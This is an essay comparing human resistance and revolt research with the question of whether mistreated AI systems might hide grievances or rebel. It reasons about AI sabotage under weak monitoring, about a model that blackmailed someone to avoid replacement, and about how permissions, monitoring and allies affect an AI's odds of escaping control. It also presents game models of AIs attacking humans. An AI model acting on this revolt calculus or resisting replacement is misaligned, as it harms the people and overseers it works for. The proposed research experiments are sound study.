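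Scott thought such acts could together have a large effect, and that deserters could leave an army unable to fight. He had been more cautious in his 1985 book *Weapons of the Weak*. In a passage reproduced in *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak*, he warned against romanticizing these methods and said they were unlikely to have more than a marginal effect on exploitation.

An AI agent could resist in some of these ways, for example by handing in poor work or claiming not to understand an instruction. It would only need to want something its operators don't want and expect trouble for saying so. But Scott counts an act as resistance only if the person intends it to weaken a superior's claims on them or to advance their own, so a sloppy summary doesn't count if the model was doing its best.

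Scott's 1990 book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, is about "hidden transcripts", the things subordinates say among themselves when the powerful can't hear. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) describes it as a book about the experience of domination and indignity. Scott's work on this experience is harder to apply to machines than his work on rice, because it concerns what subordination is like for the subordinate.

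### Hidden preferences

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that seem inevitable afterward surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he had fled the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put out the fire. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks.

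His answer is preference falsification, which means stating in public a preference that differs from the one held in private. People who hate a government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, and so they mislead each other as well as the police. In Kuran's model, a person publicly supports the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to back the opposition in public. F(S) is the social reward for joining the opposition, and f(1 − S) is the reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows with the size of that side. The person's private preference, x, runs from 0 for the government's program to 1 for the opposition's. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as the person's public position gets closer to the private one.

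Suppose N(x) is 10 times x, and a clerk's private preference is 0.9. Honesty is then worth 9 to her if she joins the opposition and 1 if she sides with the government, a difference of 8. If the government's rewards exceed the opposition's by 12, she stays loyal in public. If the opposition grows until the gap is only 7, she changes sides, although her opinion of the government is the same as before. (Her change also makes the opposition look larger to everyone else, so a small event can start a cascade.)

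Without the term N, people would change sides as soon as they benefited from doing so. Kuran thinks the term is necessary because some of the Shah's supporters kept supporting him, at great risk, even after he had fallen. An AI agent might have no such term. It would then support whoever rewarded it most, and its obedience would not be evidence of either loyalty or a suppressed wish to rebel.

Kuran's theory is hard to test, because a country full of frightened dissenters looks the same from outside as a contented one. Kuran points out that a revolution exposes so many old conflicts that a writer with a little imagination can explain it by almost any theory. His theory is better at explaining why forecasts fail than at improving them. The fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe in the year his paper appeared also surprised nearly everyone.

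### Accepting the arrangement

Some people who comply may sincerely think they should. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair, separately from their motives to think well of themselves and their group. According to *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged*, the theory traces this motive to needs to avoid uncertainty, reduce threat and share a view of the world with others.

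A stronger version of the theory predicts that the people worst off under a system will defend it most. Well-off people can think well of themselves, their group and the system without contradiction, but for poor people these beliefs conflict. Deciding that the system is fair is one way to end the discomfort.

The best-known support came from American surveys, in which low-income and Black respondents were more willing than others to restrict criticism of the government. FORRT's entry on that study, *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, lists one failed replication. That replication, *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013), examined surveys from many years and countries and found that the average effect was usually close to zero or the opposite of the prediction.

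Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions under which the prediction might still hold. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* reports their survey of 12,788 people in 30 countries. On average, people who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. The team tested eight factors that might reverse this relationship, including self-esteem, inequality and civil liberties. Some weakened it, but none reversed it.

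There are exceptions on narrower questions. In a New Zealand survey of 6,162 people, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they didn't support the political system as a whole any more than Europeans did. Māori supported it least.

So the claim about the worst-off is probably wrong as a general rule. The weaker claim, that some disadvantaged people accept the order that harms them, can still be true, because many may accept it even if their group's average support is lower. Surveys also record only what people are willing to tell a researcher. Fear would lead poor respondents to overstate their support, which could make system justification seem present when it isn't, but can't easily explain why researchers so often fail to find it.

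### Why revolt was rare in the American South

After Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831, a state legislator called the enslaved population "contented, peaceful and harmless". A 1980 review in The New York Review of Books quotes the speech and notes that the myth of the docile slave then flourished for more than a century. The myth rested on the fact that revolts in the United States were few and small. Eugene Genovese's *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979) lists four as the most important: New York City in 1712, Stono in South Carolina in 1739, Louisiana in 1811, and Turner's.

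Genovese compared the American South with the Caribbean and Brazil, where slave revolts were larger and more frequent, and listed eight conditions that made revolts more likely. The table shows four of these conditions.

| | US South | Caribbean |
|---|---|---|
| Population | White majority in every state but two | Black majority, often above 80% |
| Typical holding | About 20 slaves | 100 to 200 slaves |
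| Owners | Mostly lived on their plantations | Often absent |
| Rulers | Mostly united, with the federal army in reserve | Often at war with each other |

The other conditions that favored revolt were suitable terrain, a large share of people born in Africa, economic distress or famine, and room for independent Black leaders to emerge. Only distress is about how much people suffered, and Genovese doubts that it was enough by itself to cause a revolt. Almost four thousand slaves once died of drought and famine in the Cape Verde Islands without a revolt, while some of the greatest revolts came when conditions were improving, much as Tocqueville would have expected.

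Genovese's explanation of why enslaved people in the American South complied is close to Scott's. They came to see revolt as suicidal and concentrated on surviving, both as individuals and as a people. They still didn't accept slavery, as shown by the longing for freedom in their spirituals and their constant day-to-day resistance. Captives on ships in the domestic slave trade sometimes took over the vessel and steered for Haiti or for British protection. They had grown up under the same slavery as those on land, but being at sea gave them a place to escape to.

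Even fighting for the slaveholders was poor evidence of loyalty. When a new revolt broke out in Surinam in 1772, the Dutch freed about three hundred slaves to fight the rebels, and they fought ferociously. A captain who served there thought they did so to earn their freedom. They also could not safely surrender to the rebels, who executed them on capture.

The coastal low country of South Carolina and Georgia doesn't fit the list. Enslaved people there outnumbered whites by about nine to one, the plantations were large, the owners were often away, and many people spoke Gullah, a language of their own. Yet the Stono revolt was the only major one there in nearly two hundred years. The reviewer thought that Genovese should have discussed this, but his book contains a possible answer. A white majority surrounded even the districts where most people were Black, and the army backed up the local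 militia. Rebels who took a plantation would have had nowhere to go. Many more people ran away once federal troops invaded during the Civil War, which suggests that people had wanted to leave earlier.

### Revolts at sea

Revolts were much more common on the ships that brought people from Africa. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) estimates that 8% to 10% of slaving voyages experienced some form of insurrection. David Richardson counted 392 shipboard revolts and 93 attacks from the shore across more than 27,000 voyages (summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*). *If We Must Die* (Taylor, 2009) examines nearly five hundred shipboard rebellions, most of which crews put down quickly.

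Captives from Upper Guinea, in West Africa, made up about 10% of the people on slave ships but accounted for 40% of the revolts. Captives from the Congo basin and Angola made up nearly half of the people and accounted for 10% of the revolts. The revolt rate per person was therefore about twenty times higher among captives from Upper Guinea, though the two groups were treated broadly alike on board. Richardson suggests that a breakdown of political order in Senegambia, part of Upper Guinea, may have led traders there to sell people whom custom had previously protected.

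Revolts were also more likely on less crowded ships and on ships that carried women and children as well as men, which a theory of mistreatment would not predict. Crews thought women were docile, so they restricted them less and often kept them near the weapons, which the women could then pass to the men. Nearly two thirds of revolts took place while the ship was still in African waters.

Shipboard revolts are also the best evidence against the theory that people rebel only when they are likely to win. Almost every one ended in death or recapture, and when a ship did get back to Africa, local slavers often seized the people on board and sold them again. If the theory were right, there would have been hardly any revolts. But captives at sea knew much less about their chances than enslaved people on Southern plantations, who had a tradition that someone always betrayed a revolt. The captives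 also had less to lose, because they hadn't yet built families and communities where they were going. Whether people rebel depends on what they believe about their odds and on what submission offers them.

Even failed revolts on slave ships led traders to double their crews, which raised the cost of each voyage, and to avoid Upper Guinea when they could. Richardson estimates that the resulting fall in trade saved about a million other Africans from being shipped to the Americas.

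### Why Haiti succeeded

The revolution that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 and created independent Haiti in 1804 is the great exception. Helg (2019), in *Beyond the Image of the Male Slave Rebel*, calls it the longest and largest revolt and an exceptionally successful one. Saint-Domingue's huge Black majority and large estates don't by themselves explain this success, because Jamaica had both. Enslaved people there outnumbered whites ten to one and rose repeatedly, but never overthrew the slaveholders.

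Saint-Domingue was unusual because the people who might have crushed the revolt were divided. France was in revolution. White property owners in the colony had fallen out with property owners of mixed race, which weakened both groups and their alliance with moderates in Paris. France, Spain and Britain were competing for the colony, and the rebel leader Toussaint Louverture sided with whichever offered the most at the time while building his own army. The French Revolution also gave the rebels a political program, and they spoke of the rights of man.

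We can't tell from one success which of these conditions was essential. But slavery was also brutal in Jamaica and Surinam, so the severity of the treatment can't explain the success.

### What a compliant AI might be

An AI system that does whatever people tell it to might have no grievance, either because it judges its treatment to be fair or because it makes no such judgments. It might instead have a hidden grievance and comply because its developers can retrain it or shut it down. Or it might have no grievance only because its developers trained it to serve, so that it wants only what its users want.

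| Why the AI complies | Closest human case | If resistance became safe |
|---|---|---|
| No grievance | Someone who thinks the treatment fair | It would go on complying |
| Hidden grievance | Malaysian farmers, or Southern slaves as Genovese sees them | It would start to resist |
| Disposition to serve | None | It would go on complying |

To find a hidden grievance, researchers should change the risks of resistance while keeping the treatment the same, as the arrival of federal troops did in the low country. They could abuse some agents and treat others politely, then give both groups work that a grader seems to check only for quantity. If the abused agents padded their work more than the others, and did good work again when they expected a proper inspection, they would be behaving like Scott's farmers, who added straw and stones to make up the weight. The politely treated group is needed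 because a model may cut corners for reasons unrelated to grievance.

A clean result would be less informative, because the test works only if the agents believe that nobody is checking, and some agents in the overwork experiment could tell that they were in a study. An agent that had a hidden grievance but suspected a trap would do careful work, as a farmer would with a tithe inspector beside him.

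Even a perfect test of this kind couldn't distinguish an AI that has no complaint from one that its makers designed never to have one. The second has no close human parallel. Slaveholders had generations to make people want to serve, but according to Genovese, the slaves of the Old South never stopped expecting deliverance. People start with interests of their own, which oppressors have to work against, whereas a developer can adjust a model's weights until it shows no sign of any interest but helping. A new persona might still bring different wishes, but that would be a change in the AI rather than a release of something it had been suppressing.

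### The argument against willing servants

Like Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Bales argues against building happy servants such as Klara. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) covers only future systems with moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. A willing servant is created to satisfy human desires or follow orders, wants to do so, and has no contrary desires. Bales assumes that these servants are as well off as possible. They are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, and have wanted to serve from the moment they existed. They could leave at any time and never have to do anything immoral.

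Bales argues that creating willing AI servants would impair their autonomy, or their ability to govern themselves. Such a servant vacuums because somebody else wants a clean room. Since all its aims derive from other people's, it fails to respond to its own value as an agent, which Bales sees as a lack of self-respect.

The origin of the desires also matters. Everyone's desires have outside causes, such as genes and parents, but these don't normally make a person a tool for someone else's purposes. The servant's makers chose its deepest desires for their own benefit and gave it no other desires that might lead it to change. Bales concludes that there are strong moral reasons against creating such beings, though other considerations could outweigh those reasons.

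The philosopher Steve Petersen, who has defended robot servants, points out that people bred labradors to enjoy retrieving things and that this seems harmless. Bales answers that labradors have many desires of their own, and often want to fetch longer than their owners want them to.

A more serious reply is that the servant has lost nothing. If its makers hadn't wanted a servant, it wouldn't exist, and a freer AI built in its place would be a different individual. It also likes its life, so it is hard to identify anyone harmed by its creation. Bales responds that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband shouldn't change his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room, even if the new dish is just as good for her. A couple shouldn't conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life would be better than never existing.

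These examples don't fully answer the reply, because in both cases somebody overrides what another person wants or will want. The wife had chosen a dish, and the child would presumably grow up wanting to be free. The willing servant never wants anything other than to serve, so nobody overrides its wishes. Bales thinks that having no independent desires makes the loss of autonomy worse. That is plausible if autonomy is valuable in itself, but much less plausible if it is valuable because people mind losing it. Bales concedes that autonomy might matter only because of some feature of human psychology or culture, though he doubts it.

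If Bales is right, the obedience of such an AI would be no defense of how its makers treated it.

### Refusing to help users break unjust rules

Current models often defer to rules, including bad ones. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, gave models 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In one, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. Some requests concerned fair rules, as a control. In the rest, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it. An automated check removed cases in which a moderate, impartial person might not see the injustice immediately.

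The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with no instructions other than the user's request. Overall, the models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. Many of these refusals offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but didn't help the user do what they had asked about.

The models helped with 24.6% of requests about bad rules and 4.2% of requests about fair ones, so they made some distinction between the two. Some of their caution was about the information requested, since more than half of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. Without those requests, the refusal rate fell to 59.6%, which is still high.

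Models differed widely, with one version of GPT-5.4 helping with 7.7% of the requests about bad rules and Grok 4 helping with 58%. But Grok 4 was more permissive rather than more discerning, since it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

In 57.5% of cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but they usually declined anyway. The true share is probably lower, because the language model that graded the replies flagged such reasoning more often than human reviewers did. A model can evidently identify a rule as unjust and do nothing about it. In such cases, the argument that mistreated AI will rebel fails between its second step, registering unfairness, and its third, acquiring a motive to act.

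The study's results don't show that models would be equally deferential about their own treatment, because the rules in the study bound the user and placed no burden on the model. A model that won't help users evade an unfair rule may still evade one that applies to itself.

The refusals also aren't simple obedience, since the model is openly turning down a user's request. It most likely does so because its training rewarded caution about requests to break rules. An AI with a hidden grievance would have strong reason to give the same cautious answers, because its developers reward them. An AI that was content, or had no views about its treatment, would give them too.

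A better experiment would apply the same rule to the user in some conversations and to the agent in others. For example, an employer might change a quota retroactively and penalize whoever missed the new one. Researchers could then see whether an agent that refuses to help a worker evade the penalty will secretly evade it when the penalty applies to the agent itself.

### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

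The obvious way to find out whether an AI has a grievance is to ask it. Asking works reasonably well with people if they can answer safely. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. An anonymous survey likewise removes the penalty for honesty.

A secret ballot can't work for a model the way it does for Kuran's citizen, who lies to avoid future punishment and may answer differently if promised anonymity. A model's answer reflects training rewards that have already shaped its weights, and telling it that nobody will read the reply doesn't undo their effect. The model may have learned to say that it is content in every setting, whether or not anything in it corresponds to contentment.

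How much a report reveals depends on how much likelier it is if the model has a grievance than if it doesn't:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | grievance) / P(report | no grievance)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a grievance. Because of its training, the model says it is content 99% of the time if it has no grievance and 97% of the time if it has one. When the model says it is content, the chance of a grievance falls only from 10% to 9.8%, so the answer is very weak evidence. A complaint would raise the chance to 25%, because a model with a grievance is three times as likely to complain (3% compared with 1%).

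These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The second calculation also assumes that nothing else prompted the complaint. A leading question, a request to play a resentful robot, or a note from an earlier instance like the ones in the overwork experiment could also prompt it. A developer could also train a model to complain, and its complaints would then provide as little evidence as the other model's contentment.

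Self-reports would be more useful if they agreed with the other measures Jhaveri and colleagues recommend. But training can shape behavior too, so researchers would need to know what the training rewarded.

Researchers could also train two copies of a model differently, teaching one to say that it was content and the other to say that people had wronged it, without training either on how to act. They could then treat both copies well, and later both badly, giving them a safe chance to sabotage the work each time. If sabotage depended on the treatment and not on what each copy had learned to say, the copies' statements would not help predict it. If the copy that had learned to complain committed more sabotage even when treated well, then training a model to say it has a grievance would be one way to give it the motive to act on one.

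## Opportunity, resources and the decision to revolt

Frustration, relative deprivation and learned helplessness are theories about what mistreated people think or feel. They all have trouble explaining why so many people have grievances but very few revolt. Poverty, humiliation and unfair pay exist in almost every society in almost every year, so by themselves they can't explain why one country has an uprising and its neighbor doesn't. In the 1970s some sociologists and political scientists began to look instead at what resources rebels had and how strong their opponents were. Genovese's account of slave revolts, in which only one of the eight conditions concerned how much people suffered, appeared in the same decade.

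### Always enough discontent

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement, as long as the movement is well organized and can draw on the power and resources of an established elite. On this view, money, labor and organization are scarce. Grievances are sometimes only a secondary cause, and organizers can even create them.

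The quoted words come from two other sociologists, Turner and Killian, who called the assumption extreme. McCarthy and Zald adopted it partly because several studies had found little or no relationship between deprivation and protest. One of these, Snyder and Tilly's study of France, relied on national figures, so the evidence against grievances was weaker than it looked at the time.

Their own example is more persuasive. In the 1960s older Americans lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance program for people over 65. A lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, had organized them after the bill was already before Congress and the doctors' association had claimed that old people weren't complaining. They no doubt needed money for medical care, but that need alone had not produced a movement.

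McCarthy and Zald also drew attention to "conscience constituents", outsiders who support a cause without expecting to benefit from it, such as the white liberals from the North who joined the civil rights movement in the South. On this theory, a revolt by mistreated AI systems might depend more on which people helped them than popular writing suggests, since it usually imagines the machines acting alone.

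The theory fits lobbying in a rich democracy better than it fits revolt. The captives who revolted on slave ships had no money, no elite backing and often no common language. People have rebelled without established allies, though they may need such allies to win.

### Protest in half-open cities

Resources are only part of the explanation, because a well-funded movement can still face an opponent it can't beat. The political opportunity structure is the set of outside conditions that affect a challenger's chance of success, such as divided rulers or weak policing. According to *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff, 2004), the political scientist Peter Eisinger wrote the first study to use the idea explicitly.

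Eisinger's *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1973) used newspaper reports of 120 protests in 43 cities over six months of 1968 to compare two hypotheses. The first was that people protest because nobody listens to them, so protest should be most common in cities with the most closed governments and decline steadily as governments open up. The second was that protest is most common in cities that mix open and closed features. The second fitted the data better, for both the number of protests and their intensity. Eisinger concluded that protest is partly a sign that a political system is becoming more responsive.

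Meyer and Minkoff describe Eisinger's study as an attempt to explain riots, but he deliberately separated protest from violence. He noted that studies of riots in Black neighborhoods had found no relationship with the political environment. His result therefore applies to protest and doesn't show that rebellion peaks in the same places.

Charles Tilly gave a more general account in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), in which a group's actions depend on its interests, its organization, the resources it controls, and how much repression it expects. He also included threats, because people act to keep what they have as well as to get more.

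In 1982, Doug McAdam applied similar ideas to Black protest in the United States. The decline of cotton farming had sent many Black Southerners to northern cities, where they could vote and politicians had to take notice of them. Black churches and colleges supplied leaders and meeting places. Most of the outside money came after protest had begun, which is evidence against the importance of elite backing. Grievance also has a place in McAdam's theory, because he argued that people must come to see their situation as both unjust and changeable before they protest.

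Once scholars know that a revolt took place, they can nearly always find some opening that came before it. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, report that critics call political opportunity theory ad hoc for this reason and say it lacks clear measures. They tried to answer the criticism by counting protests in every year of the period, including the quiet ones, and found evidence that divided government created opportunities. Divided government is a milder form of the conflict in Saint-Domingue, where the rulers were at war with one another.

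### Which countries have civil wars

The largest tests of grievance against opportunity use data on civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) examined 127 wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Once they took income per person into account, ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war than uniform ones, contrary to the common view that old hatreds between groups caused these wars. The risk was higher in countries that were poor, politically unstable or populous, or that had rough terrain. On average, each $1,000 less in income per person was associated with about 41% higher odds of a war starting in a given year.

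Fearon and Laitin argue that most of these wars were rural guerrilla campaigns, which a small band can keep up for years if the police can't find it. Mountains help the band hide, and a poor state usually has weak police. They also found that measures of grievance failed to "postdict" the wars, meaning that someone who knew only those measures could not have picked out the countries where wars had already happened.

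The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler reached a similar conclusion in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), using data on wars from 1960 to 1999. Economic variables explained much more than inequality, lack of political rights and most measures of ethnic division, which explained little. They estimated that a typical country's risk of war in a five-year period was about 1% if it exported no raw materials and about 22% if such exports made up a third of its economy. They suggested that rebels can pay for a war by looting or taxing these exports. In 2005 Fearon showed that the link between these exports and war was fragile, so the findings about income are safer to rely on.

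Low income may make rebellion more likely because the police are weak, as Fearon and Laitin think, but also because poor people are angrier or give up less by joining a rebel army. We can't tell from national income which of these matters. Diversity is also a poor measure of grievance, since two groups can live side by side without either mistreating the other.

Fearon and Laitin themselves describe one way mistreatment leads to war. Weak governments often retaliate brutally and indiscriminately, which drives people who had stayed out of the fighting to join the rebels. Those people may want revenge, or they may have realized that staying home is no longer safe.

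### Inequality between groups

The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman and his colleagues argued that earlier studies had measured the wrong kind of inequality. The usual measures compare rich and poor individuals across a whole country, but wars are fought between groups. These measures can show high inequality in a country where every ethnic group has the same mix of rich and poor, and only moderate inequality in one where a single group has nearly all the money.

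*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of how much wealth each area produces. In highly unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than the average fought more often. A 2013 book by Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug added political inequality. Groups that the state excluded were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power.

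These findings revive the case for grievance as a cause of war, but they don't show that opportunity is unimportant. Cederman and his colleagues acknowledge a near-consensus that weak states and remote territory are causes. The result for rich groups is also ambiguous. Wealth estimates from a map can't show whether these groups rebel because they resent paying for the rest of the country or because they can afford an army.

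### When revolt pays

A short calculation shows how treatment and opportunity can both matter. Suppose a group that acts as one must choose between revolting and staying put. Let W be the value it places on a successful revolt, L the value of a failed one, S the value of staying put, and p the chance of success. The expected value of revolting is pW + (1 − p)L, so revolt pays if

pW + (1 − p)L > S

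Subtracting L from both sides gives p(W − L) > S − L. As long as success is better than failure, we can divide by W − L:

p > (S − L) / (W − L)

The table sets W at 100 and L at 0, and supposes that the group has a 15% chance of winning.

| Value of staying put (S) | Chance of success needed | Does revolt pay at 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | More than 20% | No |
| 10 | More than 10% | Yes |
| 0 | More than 0% | Yes |

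Worse treatment lowers S, so a group that stayed quiet at 20 should revolt at 10 although its odds are no better. A group whose treatment stays at 20 should revolt if its odds rise from 15% to 25%. Grievance theorists and opportunity theorists have concentrated on different sides of the same inequality. (A reform can raise both S and p, which may be part of the reason that the emancipation of the serfs at first increased unrest.)

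When S equals L, punishment stops working because people who stay put are already as badly off as those who try and fail. Captives on slave ships were close to this position, and they repeatedly revolted despite terrible odds. At the other extreme, an agent like Schwitzgebel's Klara values serving at least as much as anything it could win, so its S is at least as high as W. It would need a chance of success of 100% or more, so it never revolts.

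The formula also produces Eisinger's pattern if we treat protest as the same kind of gamble. To use invented numbers, S might be 5 and the chance of success 1% in a closed city, 20 and 30% in a mixed city, and 70 and 60% in an open city. The odds are good enough only in the mixed city, because protest in the closed city would almost certainly fail and people in the open city do well enough without it.

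The inequality can hold for an agent that doesn't suffer, because W, L and S represent only how the agent ranks outcomes, and a program that feels nothing could have such a ranking. S can also be low without cruelty. If an agent wants computing power and its owners give it none, its S is low even if they treat it politely.

Anger can be added as a separate term. If the act of rebelling has a value G to the rebels whether or not they win, the chance they need falls to

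(S − L − G) / (W − L)

If S is 20 and G is 10, revolt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 10%, rather than above 20% as it would be without G. Halving S would lower the threshold by the same amount. People who would rather die fighting than submit have a large G. Someone who thinks mistreated AI would want revenge is in effect claiming that mistreatment gives the AI a G as well as lowering its S.

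The calculation leaves out several factors. People act on the odds they believe they face, which may be badly wrong. They can also wait, so S should include the value of revolting later, and a group whose odds are improving may be better off waiting. A real group also has to overcome the free-rider problem to get its members to act together, since each would gain from a victory without taking part.

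### What counts as an opportunity for an AI

For an AI system, W might be the freedom to pursue some goal, L shutdown or retraining, and S continued work under human control. The system's chance of success would depend first on its permissions. An instance that can only write text to one user has very little chance, while one that can run code, send email and spend money has more. Monitoring lowers the chance by catching attempts before they succeed.

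An ordinary instance ends with its session, so a plan that takes a month has to pass through notes or other instances, where an operator might read it. The instance also gains nothing for itself from a revolt that succeeds after it ends, so to have a reason to take part, it would need to care about something that outlasts it, such as a goal it shares with later instances.

An AI could make up for some of these weaknesses with outside allies, such as users who have become attached to it, activists, or a rival company willing to run it. Competition between companies or governments might give it a choice of patrons, as competition between France, Spain and Britain did for Toussaint Louverture. This is speculation, but the history of revolts suggests watching for divisions among the people in charge as well as for discontent in AI systems.

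In the blackmail experiment with Gemma, the model learned that it was about to be replaced. If it valued avoiding replacement, not blackmailing anyone was little better than trying and failing, so even a small chance of success was worth taking, no matter how kindly the office had treated it. But steering the model toward calm reduced the blackmail without changing the situation described in its instructions. The inequality can explain this only if steering changed how the model valued the outcomes or estimated their likelihood.

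### The case for letting AI systems own property

Companies could try to prevent a revolt by lowering p, with tighter permissions and better monitoring, or by raising S. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed argument for raising S in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, because this would make the systems less likely to attack us. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

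They have in mind future systems that have different goals from ours, can anticipate what people will do, and have roughly human-level abilities. They consider today's systems too weak because people can simply turn them off. A system that could defeat humanity at no risk would have no reason to bargain.

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company has good reason to do so if the system spends resources on goals of its own. Expecting this, the system has reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down and retraining it. The payoffs in the game are invented numbers, and only their order matters.

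| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Suppose humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because they already expect humans to attack.

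The obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted, but it works only if exploiting AIs yields enough to satisfy both sides. Salib and Goldstein model the right as a rule that lets humans go on exploiting AIs but leaves the AIs with 1,500 if they obey. The AIs obey because they would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans get 3,500. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such rule can work. Humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 for them to obey and keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation to leaving the AIs alone, and those amounts add up to more than 3,999.

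In this version of the model, greater human altruism would make humans less safe, an odd result that Salib and Goldstein accept. If humans stopped exploiting the AIs and left them alone, the AIs could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. The modeled AIs feel no gratitude and lose nothing by betraying people who trust them.

Trade is supposed to give an AI a reason not to attack. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, with a court to enforce the deal. Each exchange has a payoff of only 3 for each side, but they can repeat it, whereas an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Property rights would stop others from seizing what the AI earns, and the right to sue would stop people from extorting it. Salib and Goldstein note that the Portuguese Inquisition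 targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could take their wealth.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favored peace. These effects are real, but the people in both cases had many reasons besides profit not to kill their neighbors, while profit is the only reason in the model.

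### How patient and trusting the players must be

The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that if players value later gains less, cooperation will generally just take more exchanges to win. That isn't so once the players are impatient enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before it, an endless series is worth

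3 / (1 − d)

An endless series of exchanges is worth more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges will make peace the better choice. If the two sides traded once a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about a fifth a year would do better to attack. An AI might discount the future that much because it expects its owners to replace it or people to take its rights away. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but some threshold always exists.

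The players also need to trust each other. Even with contracts, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan. Suppose peace is worth 5,001 to an AI, which thinks humans will keep it with probability q. Peace then has an expected value of 5,001q, and attacking has an expected value of 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Peace is better only if q is above 99.9%. If peace is worth 10,000, q only has to be above about 17%.

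Salib and Goldstein recognize the stag hunt and reply that the gains from peace would be far greater than 5,000. They also suggest granting rights early, while AI is still weak. People would then be giving up some of what the AI produced when they could have kept it all, so granting rights early would be a more believable sign of good intentions than a promise.

### Whether rights would buy peace

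The argument also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could stay valuable even if AI were better at every job, for the same reason that a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour hires an accountant. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, and the accountant charges $300. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do best to take the power supply and let us starve. They admit that their scheme fails in that case.

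Rights might also raise p, because an AI with money could buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Suppose p is 5% and S is 10, with W at 100 and L at 0 as before. The AI would not revolt, because p would have to be above 10%. If property raises S to 60 but wealth raises p to 70%, the AI would revolt, because p is now above the 60% it needs.

Salib and Goldstein answer that a weak system would remain weak even with money, and that any system that money could make dangerous was already a threat without it. This nearly settles the question by definition. Their practical proposals are more convincing. They would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without supervision or to invest in weapons, require them to record how they use computing power, and scale penalties to how much a violation helped the AI gain power. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves or keep their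 capabilities private. A fine can deter an AI that owns something, which is the best reason to think rights and control could work together.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* objects that an AI might want exactly what the law prohibits, and that wherever the law draws the line, some AIs will gain by crossing it. The commenter imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it loses everything when caught, its expected wealth is still 1.2 times what it has now, so it gains on average from the crime even though it has a lot to lose. Bargaining with such an AI might amount to paying extortion, and the AI could demand more soon afterward.

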